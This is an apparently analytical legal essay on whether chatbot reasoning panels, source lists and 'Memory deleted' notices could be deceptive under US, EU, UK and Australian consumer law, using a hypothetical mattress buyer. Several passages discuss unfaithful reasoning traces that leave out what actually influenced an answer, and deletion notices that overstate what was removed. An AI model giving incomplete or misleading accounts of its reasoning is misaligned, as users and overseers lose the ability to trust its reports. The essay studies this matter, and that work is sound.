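Sayyed classes "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, along with xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking". Sayyed argues that these phrases express aspirations nobody could prove false, and that the FTC reverses the puffery doctrine when it treats taglines as binding warranties.

Szóka and colleagues support this view with Prager University v. Google, a 2020 appeals court decision. PragerU, which makes conservative videos, objected to YouTube's moderation of them and cited YouTube's statements that everyone deserves a voice and that people should be able to speak freely. The court called such statements opinion or puffery. Szóka and colleagues also note that the Encyclopedia Americana promised accuracy and freedom from bias in 1922. The FTC has brought cases against encyclopedia publishers, but those cases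 concerned how the publishers sold their books.

A company could make the same argument about the label "thinking" on a reasoning panel. People have long said that a slow computer is "thinking", and the word may mean only that the user has to wait. A user who took it as a factual claim about a mind would be making the same kind of mistake as someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

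The best reply is that the word's setting matters, even if the word alone makes no enforceable promise. Unlike a slogan, which describes a product in general, the panel's label introduces particular sentences about the user's own question. In the mattress exchange, the specific sentences about firmness and return policies could lead the buyer to believe that these considerations produced the recommendation.

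The word "thinking" also becomes measurable when a company sells it by the amount. If a ChatGPT subscriber selects "Extended thinking" and gets no more computation than "Standard thinking" provides, a usage record could settle the complaint without anyone having to define thinking. The puffery objection probably defeats a case based on the label alone, but it is much weaker against one based on the whole panel, and it has almost no force against a status line such as "Memory updated".

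### What the FTC would have to prove

Sayyed's second objection is that the FTC has assumed what consumers understand. Sayyed cites Kraft v. FTC for the rule that the Commission needs outside evidence of an implied claim unless the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, and would apply that rule separately to each company and each representation.

Kraft shows that the Commission can find an implied claim without a survey. Kraft's advertisements said that each slice of its cheese was made from five ounces of milk, and they emphasized calcium. The Commission found an implied claim that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, when processing had removed about 30% of the calcium. The court upheld that finding and rejected Kraft's argument that the First Amendment required survey evidence.

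ECM BioFilms v. FTC (2017) concerned an additive that the company said made plastic "biodegradable". The Commission used surveys in finding that a significant minority of consumers took this to mean that the plastic would break down within five years.

"Thinking" is closer to "biodegradable" than to the cheese advertisements, because the word can convey several things and the panel includes no statement that its list of considerations is complete. The FTC would probably need a survey to establish the strong reading. The first-person wording alone might be enough to establish the more modest message that the answering model wrote these sentences.

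Critics have a good case that the FTC's proposal lacks such evidence. Szóka and colleagues trace its statistic about unchecked answers to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims. They point out that the other users may have been busy, lazy or not very invested in the answer. Sayyed adds that people may rely on a system while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

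The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object in joint comments that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it expects companies to substantiate their own claims. They also note that xAI offers "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic advertises safety, so consumers have reason to expect different things from the two products.

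Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), complains that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer. The law does not require this, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, acknowledges in its comment.

#### Materiality and the market

Materiality raises a similar problem. The FTC presumes that certain categories of claims are material, and Sayyed points to an endnote in the Deception Statement that promises "special caution" with implied claims outside those categories. A company could argue that the reasoning panel falls outside them because people buy a chatbot for its answers.

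Critics also expect competition to provide some of the protection that the FTC otherwise would. Szóka and colleagues note that users can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. Sayyed criticizes the FTC for ignoring its own reluctance to pursue sellers of cheap, easily evaluated products, but concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others.

Comparison shopping works poorly for these displays. The mattress buyer can compare recommendations from three chatbots, but she can't tell which panel accurately shows what led to the answer. She also can't inspect the companies' databases to see which ones erased her note. If users can't tell whether a panel is accurate, competition rewards the company whose panel is most convincing.

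The FTC can also partly answer the demand for evidence with its policy on advertising substantiation, which requires a company to have support for a claim before making it. The FTC recognizes that firms are unlikely to have support for implied claims they don't believe they are making, but it still expects them to be aware of reasonable interpretations and to have support for those in advance. A company that tests every other part of its interface on users would have trouble explaining why it never asked them what they took the panel to mean. But the policy covers only reasonable interpretations, so the FTC must still show that the strong reading is reasonable.

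#### The companies' warnings

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that favors light regulation, argues that companies have already corrected any exaggerated expectations. It quotes warnings from six AI providers that their outputs may be wrong. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, tell users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them. ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim, but it considers these warnings much more specific than the slogans.

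General warnings that outputs may be inaccurate fit the displays less well. Knowing that a recommendation may be wrong does not tell a user that the reasons shown may not be the ones that produced it. The warning might even lead her to read the panel more carefully, hoping to catch a mistake. It would also hardly prepare anyone for a delete button that leaves the data in place.

### Unfaithful traces as a technical limit

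The FTC's proposal exempts hallucinations, and Sayyed wants the final version to keep that exemption and extend it to safety training, refusals that follow disclosed policies, and ordinary trade-offs among objectives. A company could ask for the same exemption for unfaithful reasoning traces, since it may know of no reliable way to prevent them.

Separating technical limits from design choices is harder than the exemption suggests. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the proposal, explains that a model has no natural state for developers to steer it away from. Even the hallucination rate depends partly on developers' decisions about when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a related difficulty in product liability, where a defect is harder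 to tell from expected behavior if hallucination is intrinsic to language models.

ZwillGen uses this point against the FTC, but it also weakens the companies' defense of unfaithful traces. Developers decide whether training rewards short or tidy traces, how much of a trace the summarizer keeps, and whether anyone checks the summary against the original. Some apparent limits may result from those decisions.

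Even if the limit is real and no available training method would remove it, the company still chooses the label and the display, as with the inaccurate fuel gauge. That choice is harder to defend if the company knows about the gap, and companies do know about it, at least in general terms. Anthropic's researchers published measurements in 2025 of how often reasoning models leave out influences on their answers, and OpenAI's caveats about traces and Sources lists show a similar awareness. A company that had measured the omissions could not plausibly present them as an unforeseen malfunction.

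The company's best reply is that it may know from testing how often traces omit a decisive consideration, but not whether the mattress panel omits one. Nearly every instrument makes errors, and a thermometer that is sometimes a degree off does not deceive its owner. This is a good argument against requiring the company to flag each unfaithful panel. It is a weaker argument against requiring a general qualification or a more modest label, such as "Working notes", because the company can provide either without knowing which panels are unfaithful.

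As an alternative to the FTC's proposal, ZwillGen suggests asking what a company claims about its system and whether it can support the claim with evidence. This test would be demanding for a company that presented a reasoning display as the model's reasons for its answer, because the company would need evidence that the display usually gives those reasons. It would need very little evidence if it claimed only to show text the model generated while producing the answer.

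Technical limits are a weaker excuse for failing to delete saved memories, because engineers know how to delete a stored record and confirm that it is gone. Backups and copies may take time to clear, but the company can describe that delay accurately. It would have a better excuse if it had trained a model on the conversation, since removing one fact from a trained model is much harder than deleting a database row.

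### Free speech

The free-speech objection could defeat a case even if the FTC proved all three parts of its deception test. It relies mainly on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderated users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but it said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts in their main feeds, and that a state may not change that selection because it considers it biased.

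ICLE extends this reasoning to AI companies, which select training material and set policies for what their models produce. It also cites Zhang v. Baidu (2014), in which a federal court in New York protected a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy material. Public Knowledge and its co-signers imagine the FTC announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth and must carry a prominent disclaimer if they put ideology ahead of accuracy. They expect nobody would see that as simple consumer protection.

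Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Justice Barrett raised but did not resolve the question of AI in a separate opinion in Moody, and Sayyed thinks the answer will depend on the application. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered the issue in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The complaint included claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

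FIRE, a free-speech organization, filed a brief arguing that the judge had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that the judge had misused Barrett's opinion, which was about algorithms that sort other people's posts. The parties later settled, so no appeals court resolved the dispute.

#### The company's label and the model's text

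The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, and does not protect it when it is misleading. The core example of commercial speech is speech that only proposes a transaction. In Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products (1983), the Supreme Court considered pamphlets that were advertisements, mentioned a product, and were sent with an economic motive. None of these features alone was enough to make the pamphlets commercial speech, but the combination supported that classification.

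Szóka and colleagues argue that chatbot answers are generally noncommercial and that the FTC has never policed such speech for accuracy. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because the agency could not do so without evaluating the news itself.

The critics do accept some FTC authority over speech about an expressive product. Public Knowledge and its co-signers distinguish representations about a product from the product's content, and agree that the FTC can act on AI companies' data practices and marketing claims. FTC v. Agora Financial (2020), as Szóka and colleagues describe it, applied a similar distinction to a book about treating diabetes. The court would not judge the book's medical theories, but it found two actionable claims in the advertising: that the treatment did not involve changing one's diet, when part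 of it did, and that science had proven it could reverse diabetes in 28 days.

A company's label and a model's text therefore need separate treatment. The company chooses the words "Thinking" and "Memory updated" and shows them to every user. These labels describe the company's own product but are not advertisements and do not propose a sale, so they only partly fit Bolger. The memory notice is the easier case for the FTC because it reports what the company did with a customer's data and expresses no opinion.

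The model's sentences about mattresses are much closer to the answer itself. If the answer is protected speech, a sentence in the trace about the merits of a firm mattress probably is too. But the trace may also imply something about the product, namely that these considerations produced the recommendation. Szóka and colleagues contend that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy. Faithfulness is different, because a court could decide whether the brother's remark changed the recommendation without deciding which mattress is better. It also would not have to take a political side, which avoids one of the critics' main complaints about the FTC's proposal.

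The newspaper comparison remains a problem for this reply. A newspaper that misdescribed how it reported a story would also make a false statement about its process, yet few people would want the FTC to prosecute it. If a court considered a chatbot more like a newspaper than like Office Depot's computer scan, it might fully protect the trace. Falsity alone would not remove that protection. As ICLE notes, the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that the First Amendment protected a man who lied about having received the Medal of Honor. The FTC would have a better argument about a reasoning summary than about a raw trace, since the company uses a second model to describe the first model's reasoning to customers.

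#### What the government could make a company disclose

Even if the FTC could punish a misleading display, the First Amendment would limit the disclosures it could order. The main precedent is Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial". In National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient standard to a California law requiring some pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion.

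Sayyed and the digital rights groups think the FTC's proposal could fail this test if it made companies describe their design choices as ideological. The groups are more receptive to disclosures of existing facts. They suggest the government might be able to require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, because this would not make anyone profess a belief.

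By that standard, the disclosure "A separate model wrote this summary" would be easy to defend. "This text may leave out factors that affected the answer" should be too, if the company's own tests support it. "This is not the model's real reasoning" would be much riskier, since researchers disagree about what a model's real reasoning is. The FTC could avoid some of this difficulty by prohibiting the misleading label and letting the company choose a replacement.

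### Sayyed's limit applied to four displays

Sayyed proposes limiting the FTC to objectively verifiable representations. This would avoid much of the free-speech problem, because no one would have to decide which answer is best. The proposal would affect four common displays differently.

An investigator testing the label "thinking" could check whether the model generated working text before the answer, and how much, but not whether this deserved to be called thought. Under Sayyed's limit, a company could therefore be liable for showing an animated "Thinking" panel while the model generated no such text, but not for using the word to describe ordinary computation.

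A stated reason is harder to check. "I recommend the second mattress because it is firmer" makes one claim about the mattress and another about why the chatbot recommended it. A laboratory could measure firmness, but that claim is part of the advice, and checking it would not show why the model gave that advice. To test the second claim, an investigator could run the same conversation many times with and without the brother's remark. If the model recommended the second mattress in 80% of runs with the remark and 30% without it, the remark plainly influenced the recommendation. This would be good evidence that the model's stated reasons tend to be incomplete, though it would not prove what decided the one answer the buyer received. Sayyed's limit would therefore allow some cases about stated reasons, most likely those based on a pattern across many conversations.

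"Searched these sources" fits the limit well, since server records can show which pages the system requested and when. If the list includes a page the system never opened, the claim is false even if the answer is right. The records would be less useful if users took the list to mean that the answer was based on those pages. A system can retrieve a page without using it, and showing that this happened would require the same kind of repeated testing as checking a stated reason.

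"Memory deleted" is the easiest of the four to verify. An investigator with access to the company's systems could look for the note, its copies and its backups, and check whether later conversations still drew on it. Users have no such access, so verification would depend on an audit or a legal demand for records. Even a complete search would not settle whether "memory" meant only the saved note or also the chat it came from. Sayyed's rule would then require evidence of how users understand the word.

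## How the answer changes under state, European, British and Australian law

The mattress buyer cannot sue under Section 5, because only the FTC enforces it. Other consumer laws would let her bring her own case, and some require less proof of what users understood. To compare them, suppose she pays a monthly subscription for the chatbot. The panel listed firmness and return policies, testing shows that her brother's remark changed the recommendation, and she bought the second mattress. She later deleted the note about her back, and the app displayed "Memory deleted". A month later, the chatbot recommended an office chair "given your back pain".

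No known court decision applies the laws below to displays like these, so the conclusions about her case are inferences from the statutes and from cases about other products.

### California and other US states

Every US state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and most let consumers as well as the attorney general sue. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "fraudulent" practices, a broader category than ordinary fraud. A plaintiff must show that the practice is likely to deceive a significant portion of reasonable consumers, but need not show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

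She does have to show a loss, because a 2004 ballot measure requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property as a result of the practice. The California Supreme Court read this requirement generously in Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), a case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court held that buyers who would not have bought them without the label had lost money. The mattress buyer could similarly say that she would not have paid for another month of the chatbot if she had known its delete button didn't work. She would find it harder to say that she subscribed to see the model's true reasons.

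Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can get an injunction and their money back, but not damages. She would have difficulty recovering the price of the mattress because she paid a shop, not the chatbot company. A second California statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, allows damages and attorney's fees when a company misrepresents the characteristics of goods or services. A company can avoid those damages by proving it made an honest error despite reasonable precautions and then corrected it. A bug in the deletion code might qualify, but omissions from reasoning traces probably would not if the company's own researchers had already measured how often they occur.

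Private plaintiffs in California also can't use the FTC's substantiation policy. In a 2003 case against King Bio, a maker of homeopathic remedies, a state appeals court held that a private plaintiff must prove a claim false and can't just point to a lack of evidence for it. To prove that the panel was false, the buyer would need the company's records, or an expert who could rerun the conversation with and without her brother's remark. The office chair answer is some evidence against the deletion notice, although the company could reply that the fact came from an old chat and not the deleted note.

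People who use a chatbot for free have no payment to recover. In Brown v. Google, the Incognito case, the judge accepted evidence of a market for browsing data as a way to show economic loss, and a free user could try the same argument about a memory the company kept. New York makes it somewhat easier to sue over small losses. Its statute gives an injured consumer actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, and does not require proof that she relied on the false statement. In either California or New York, an arbitration clause in the company's terms could keep her out of court and stop her from joining a class action.

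State officials face fewer obstacles. California's attorney general and district attorneys can seek up to $2,500 for each violation without showing that anyone lost money, so the total could be large for a notice that appears on millions of screens. But state cases, whether brought by officials or private plaintiffs, would still face the same First Amendment objections as FTC cases. Free-speech objections carry less weight abroad. European human rights law protects commercial speech but gives governments considerable room to regulate it, and Australia's implied constitutional freedom covers only political communication.

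### The European Union

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its national law. According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive covers conduct before, during and after a transaction, and it applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers there. It therefore covers a status line that appears long after the user subscribed, even if the company is in California.

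A practice is misleading under the directive if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about matters such as the product's main characteristics. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

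According to the directive's preamble, national courts should use their own judgment, not a statistical test, to determine how the average consumer would typically react. A European authority could therefore find, without the survey that the FTC would probably need, that the "Thinking" panel conveys the strong reading. The European standard is less favorable to the buyer in another respect, because it considers the typical reaction, while the FTC can act when a significant minority of reasonable people take away a false message. If a fifth of users took the panel on the strong reading, the FTC might have a case where a European authority did not.

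In a 2015 case against UPC, a Hungarian cable company, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a single error affecting a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if the company made it by accident and the customer could have found the correct information himself. UPC had told a departing customer the wrong end date for the period his last bill covered, and he ended up paying two providers at once. Under the court's reasoning, a chatbot company could not defend a false deletion notice by saying that deletion nearly always works, or that users could have learned from a help article where the other copies are.

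The requirement of a transactional decision is harder to satisfy. Such a decision is a choice about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or about exercising contractual rights, so buying the mattress and renewing the subscription both qualify. The buyer would have to show that the panel was likely to affect one of those choices, for example because a typical customer would have compared more mattresses after learning that a relative's opinion had changed the advice. Telling the chatbot about her medication is not obviously a transactional decision, although Commission guidance treats continuing to use a service as one.

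The directive also prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or presenting it unclearly or too late. The fact that a second model wrote the summary might count as material, but only if knowing it would change what people buy or keep.

National authorities can order a company to stop and can fine it, and consumer organizations can sue on behalf of groups. Since 2022, member states have also had to let individual consumers claim compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. An authority could act even if nobody had suffered a loss, but the buyer would need a loss to claim compensation. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, she could also demand that the company erase the note, without proving that she had been misled.

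#### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in all member states. It would keep the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions and add new ones for digital products. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft would write into the law itself the principle that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would help the buyer, because a memory notice mostly influences whether and how she keeps using the chatbot.

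Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair. An authority might then be able to challenge a misleading panel without proving that it affected a purchase. But Article 10 also refers to interfaces that "otherwise" distort consumers' economic behavior, so a company could argue that deception matters only when it distorts that behavior too. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

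The draft's most detailed AI provisions concern software that makes contracts for consumers. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), lawyers at William Fry explain that the provider of such an agent would have to disclose any payment for proposing a contract and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had told the agent to act alone. If the chatbot could order the mattress itself and the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation, the company would have to tell the buyer about the payment first. The rule would not require the company to disclose the influence of her brother's remark, because the remark is not a payment or a conflict of interest.

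The 2005 directive still applies because the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The proposed rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy has already used European consumer law to investigate a chatbot, though over a different defect. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from a consumer advice center, lists the provisions at issue as Articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which are Italy's version of the directive's rules on unfair and misleading practices. The authority complained that DeepSeek did not disclose the risk on its homepage, registration page or login page, according to BDK Advokati's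 *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. It considered this information essential to an informed choice about whether to use the product.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company can avoid hallucinations. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek argued that it had met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting the model consult outside sources when it answers.

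Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that Italy's antitrust authority, AGCM, had ended the case in return for binding commitments. On April 30 the authority announced the result along with similar commitments from the French developer Mistral and the operator of the NOVA AI app. According to the authority, the companies added permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and clearer warnings before users sign up or pay. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, which the authority acknowledged current technology cannot eliminate. The authority found no infringement and imposed no fines. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* adds that if the companies fail to comply within 120 days, the cases would reopen and could bring fines of up to about $11.6 million.

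The FTC's July 2026 proposal exempts hallucinations, whereas the Italian authority treated failure to warn users about them as a possible violation. Under the Italian theory, companies have a reason to warn users because hallucinations are unavoidable. In Italy, a company that defends unfaithful reasoning traces as a limit of the technology could likewise be excused for producing them but still have to tell users about them.

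The case is a weak precedent. DeepSeek settled before the authority ruled on its defense, and the dispute concerned the accuracy of answers, not the faithfulness of displayed reasoning. The risk of a wrong answer is directly relevant to a consumer's decision to use a chatbot at all. An authority would have to explain why the risk of an incomplete explanation matters as much to the average consumer.

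### The United Kingdom

British law started from the same EU directive. The consumer chapter of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the UK's version in April 2025 but kept most of its structure, including the concepts of the average consumer and the transactional decision. The act defines a misleading action as giving false or misleading information about a product, or presenting information in a way that is likely to deceive overall, even if every statement is true. The act applies to conduct before or after a sale.

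The act's rule on omissions is useful against a company that relies on explanations in help articles. A company omits information if it provides that information "in such a way that the consumer is unlikely to see it". If users need to know that deleting a saved memory leaves the original chat in place, saying so on a page that few of them open may not be enough. A court would also consider how little room a small panel or a two-word notice leaves, and whether the company used other means to inform people.

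The buyer's decision to buy the mattress counts as a transactional decision, because the act covers practices that promote another trader's product as well as the company's own. Her decision to keep the subscription counts too. Merely confiding in the chatbot seems to fall outside the definition, which covers only decisions about supplying, keeping or disposing of a product and exercising contractual rights. The FTC's materiality test is broader because it also includes other conduct regarding a product.

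Local trading standards authorities and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national regulator, enforce these rules and don't need to prove intent in a civil case. Misleading actions and omissions can also be crimes, punishable by up to two years in prison. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that the offense resulted from a mistake, an accident or another cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A company that had never tested whether its delete button worked would struggle to prove that it had taken those precautions.

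The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. It also tells them not to overstate what their AI can do, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possible compensation for customers. In one example, a service that uses an agent to recommend the cheapest deals should disclose how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. If the mattress shop ran the chatbot, this advice would nearly cover the panel, because a list of reasons beside a recommendation in effect explains how the system ranked the products. But the guidance does not discuss displayed reasoning or memory.

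According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), buyers' own remedies still come from the 2008 regulations, because the new act's rights of redress will not take effect until the government makes further regulations. Under the 2008 regulations, a consumer who entered a contract or made a payment because of a misleading action may be able to cancel within 90 days, or claim a discount of 25% to 100% depending on how serious the matter was. The consumer can also claim damages for further financial loss and for distress, unless the company shows that it took due care.

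These private rights cover misleading actions but not omissions. They cover the false deletion notice if it was a significant factor in a later payment. To claim over the panel, the buyer would have to argue that its overall presentation deceived her about how the chatbot reached its recommendation. A complaint that the panel left out her brother's remark would not be enough.

### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is the broadest of these provisions. It prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in the course of business, including conduct that is only likely to mislead, according to the text reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Australian Consumer Law*. It doesn't require intent or separate proof that the conduct was material or affected a transaction. The buyer would have to show that the display was likely to lead reasonable users into error. According to the law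 firm Gilbert + Tobin, silence can mislead if the missing fact is important to an accurate overall impression, and a literally true statement can mislead if it has a false secondary meaning.

The country's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), used section 18 and related provisions in a case about Google's location settings. Two Android settings, Location History and Web & App Activity, both allowed Google to collect and keep identifiable location data, and Web & App Activity was on by default. Some users who turned off Location History saw screens suggesting that this was enough to stop the collection. The screen explaining Web & App Activity did not mention location, according to Allens' *Federal Court makes landmark decision on data transparency*.

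Justice Thawley of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Google in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2021). He considered the range of reasonable responses among users who saw Google's screens, and found that some reasonable users would have been misled. Google had proposed that the court instead imagine a single typical user, who could respond in only one way. The judge accepted that people who read all the relevant screens or the privacy policy might have understood the position. But Bowe, Pearse and Gunning, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, report that he did not think it reasonable to expect users to do that. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that he also drew on expert evidence from behavioral economics about how people respond to information on screens.

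In 2022 the court ordered Google to pay a penalty of A$60 million, which Google and the ACCC had jointly proposed. The ACCC estimated that the users of 1.3 million Australian accounts may have viewed a misleading screen. The penalty was based on more specific bans on false representations, because a breach of section 18 alone carries no penalty. Most of the conduct occurred before the maximum penalties rose sharply in September 2018.

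The settings in that case closely resemble a chatbot's memory controls. A user who deletes a saved memory but leaves chat history reference on has removed one source of personal data and kept another, much like an Android user with Location History off and Web & App Activity on. If the deletion notice suggests that the chatbot will no longer use the fact, the Google ruling is a better precedent for the buyer than any of the American settlements, because a judge decided it after a trial. It doesn't guarantee that the buyer would win. The ACCC failed to prove some of its allegations in the location case, and in 2022 the Federal Court of Australia dismissed another ACCC case, over a Google notice about changes to the use of account holders' data.

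The panel would also be easier to challenge in Australia than in Europe, since the buyer would not have to connect it to a purchase. Anyone can sue for an injunction under the Australian Consumer Law. But to get damages, she would need to show that the misleading conduct caused her a loss, and she may not have one if the second mattress suits her back and was worth its price.

### Laws that require the real reasons

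These consumer laws apply only if the explanation a chatbot company chooses to show is misleading, and none of them requires the company to explain an answer. By contrast, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe "the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so even if she would not see why it mattered.

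This is close to the strong reading of a reasoning trace. A lender that refused the mattress buyer credit because of her brother's remark, but told her in writing that the reason was her income, would violate the rule even if her income also gave it grounds to refuse. She could sue for any actual loss and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

In the EU, the Court of Justice interpreted a similar right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain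 how far different personal data would have changed the result. Rerunning the mattress conversation without the brother's remark would similarly help show how far the remark affected the answer. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Both rules depend on someone making a decision about a person. The American rule covers lenders that refuse credit or take similar action against an applicant or borrower. The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot that recommends a mattress makes no such decision, because the user remains free to ignore it. That could change if another business relied on the chatbot's output. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice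 held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR right could therefore apply to a chatbot that scored loan applicants.

The lending rules are also relevant to the objection that courts can't tell whether stated reasons are the real ones. Since the 1970s, US regulators have required lenders to report their actual reasons. But a traditional credit score is a sum of known factors, so a lender can calculate how many points the applicant lost on each one. A language model has no such list of points, so checking its stated reasons takes repeated experiments.

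## What users take the displays to mean

A court would have to decide what the buyer understood the mattress panel to mean before it could decide whether the panel was false. She might have taken it to mean that firmness and return policies determined the recommendation, or only that the system was busy. Her understanding of the panel is separate from whether she trusts the chatbot or buys the mattress. She could understand the panel in the first way and not believe it, or follow the advice without looking at the panel. Experiments on whether traces make people accept wrong answers are therefore relevant to materiality, but they can't establish what people understood the traces to mean.

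### How the FTC proves an implied claim

The FTC examines the display itself before turning to outside evidence, and small details can decide the matter at that first stage. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the Seventh Circuit described a commercial for cheese slices in which the FTC had found a calcium claim based on four features: the word "has" in "Kraft has five ounces per slice", the repetition of that amount, the word "so" connecting the milk to the calcium in a child's bones, and a picture of milk rising to a five-ounce mark on a glass. Kraft later changed "has" to "is made from" and added a note that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The judge who first heard the case found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression.

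The Commission can also look at an advertisement and find that it doesn't make an alleged claim. The same judge had concluded that a second commercial, about a school photograph, implied that Kraft slices had more calcium than imitation slices. The Commission disagreed because the commercial never compared the two products and the outside evidence didn't support the judge's conclusion.

For the mattress panel, the summary's wording could matter as much as the label. If the text ended with "So the second mattress is the better choice", the FTC could argue that "so" ties the recommendation to the considerations listed above it. That argument would be much weaker if the text only mentioned firmness and return policies.

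Kraft objected that a handful of commissioners could not know what shoppers see in an advertisement, especially when the complaint had already told them which claims to look for. It added that companies suing competitors over implied claims under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, generally do need outside evidence. The court rejected the objection and reviewed the Commission's findings deferentially. The objection is stronger when commissioners interpret a reasoning panel, because they have watched food commercials all their lives but consumer chatbots have had reasoning panels only since about 2024.

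The strongest outside evidence of what users take a display to mean is a survey of people who have seen it. The Commission took this view of surveys in Thompson Medical (1984), a case about advertising that falsely implied that Aspercreme, a pain-relieving cream, contained aspirin. Sayyed quotes the appeals court in ECM BioFilms, the "biodegradable" case, which called such surveys "a valid form of extrinsic evidence".

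### What readers make of reasoning text

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later sentence, which is close to the question of what users take displayed reasoning to mean.

The researchers took 30 traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they concluded that the model had depended on the removed one. They then recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees and gave each 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences and asked which one, if removed, would change the later sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how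 the changed sentence would begin.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four choices, the correct one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another choice looks like the obvious answer because it restates the problem, including the 60 meters. Removing the restatement made no difference, perhaps because the model could still get the distance from the original problem.

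Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have produced 25%. The best score was 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI helped, and people who spent longer on a question did no better on it. Participants got 38% right on DeepSeek's traces and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

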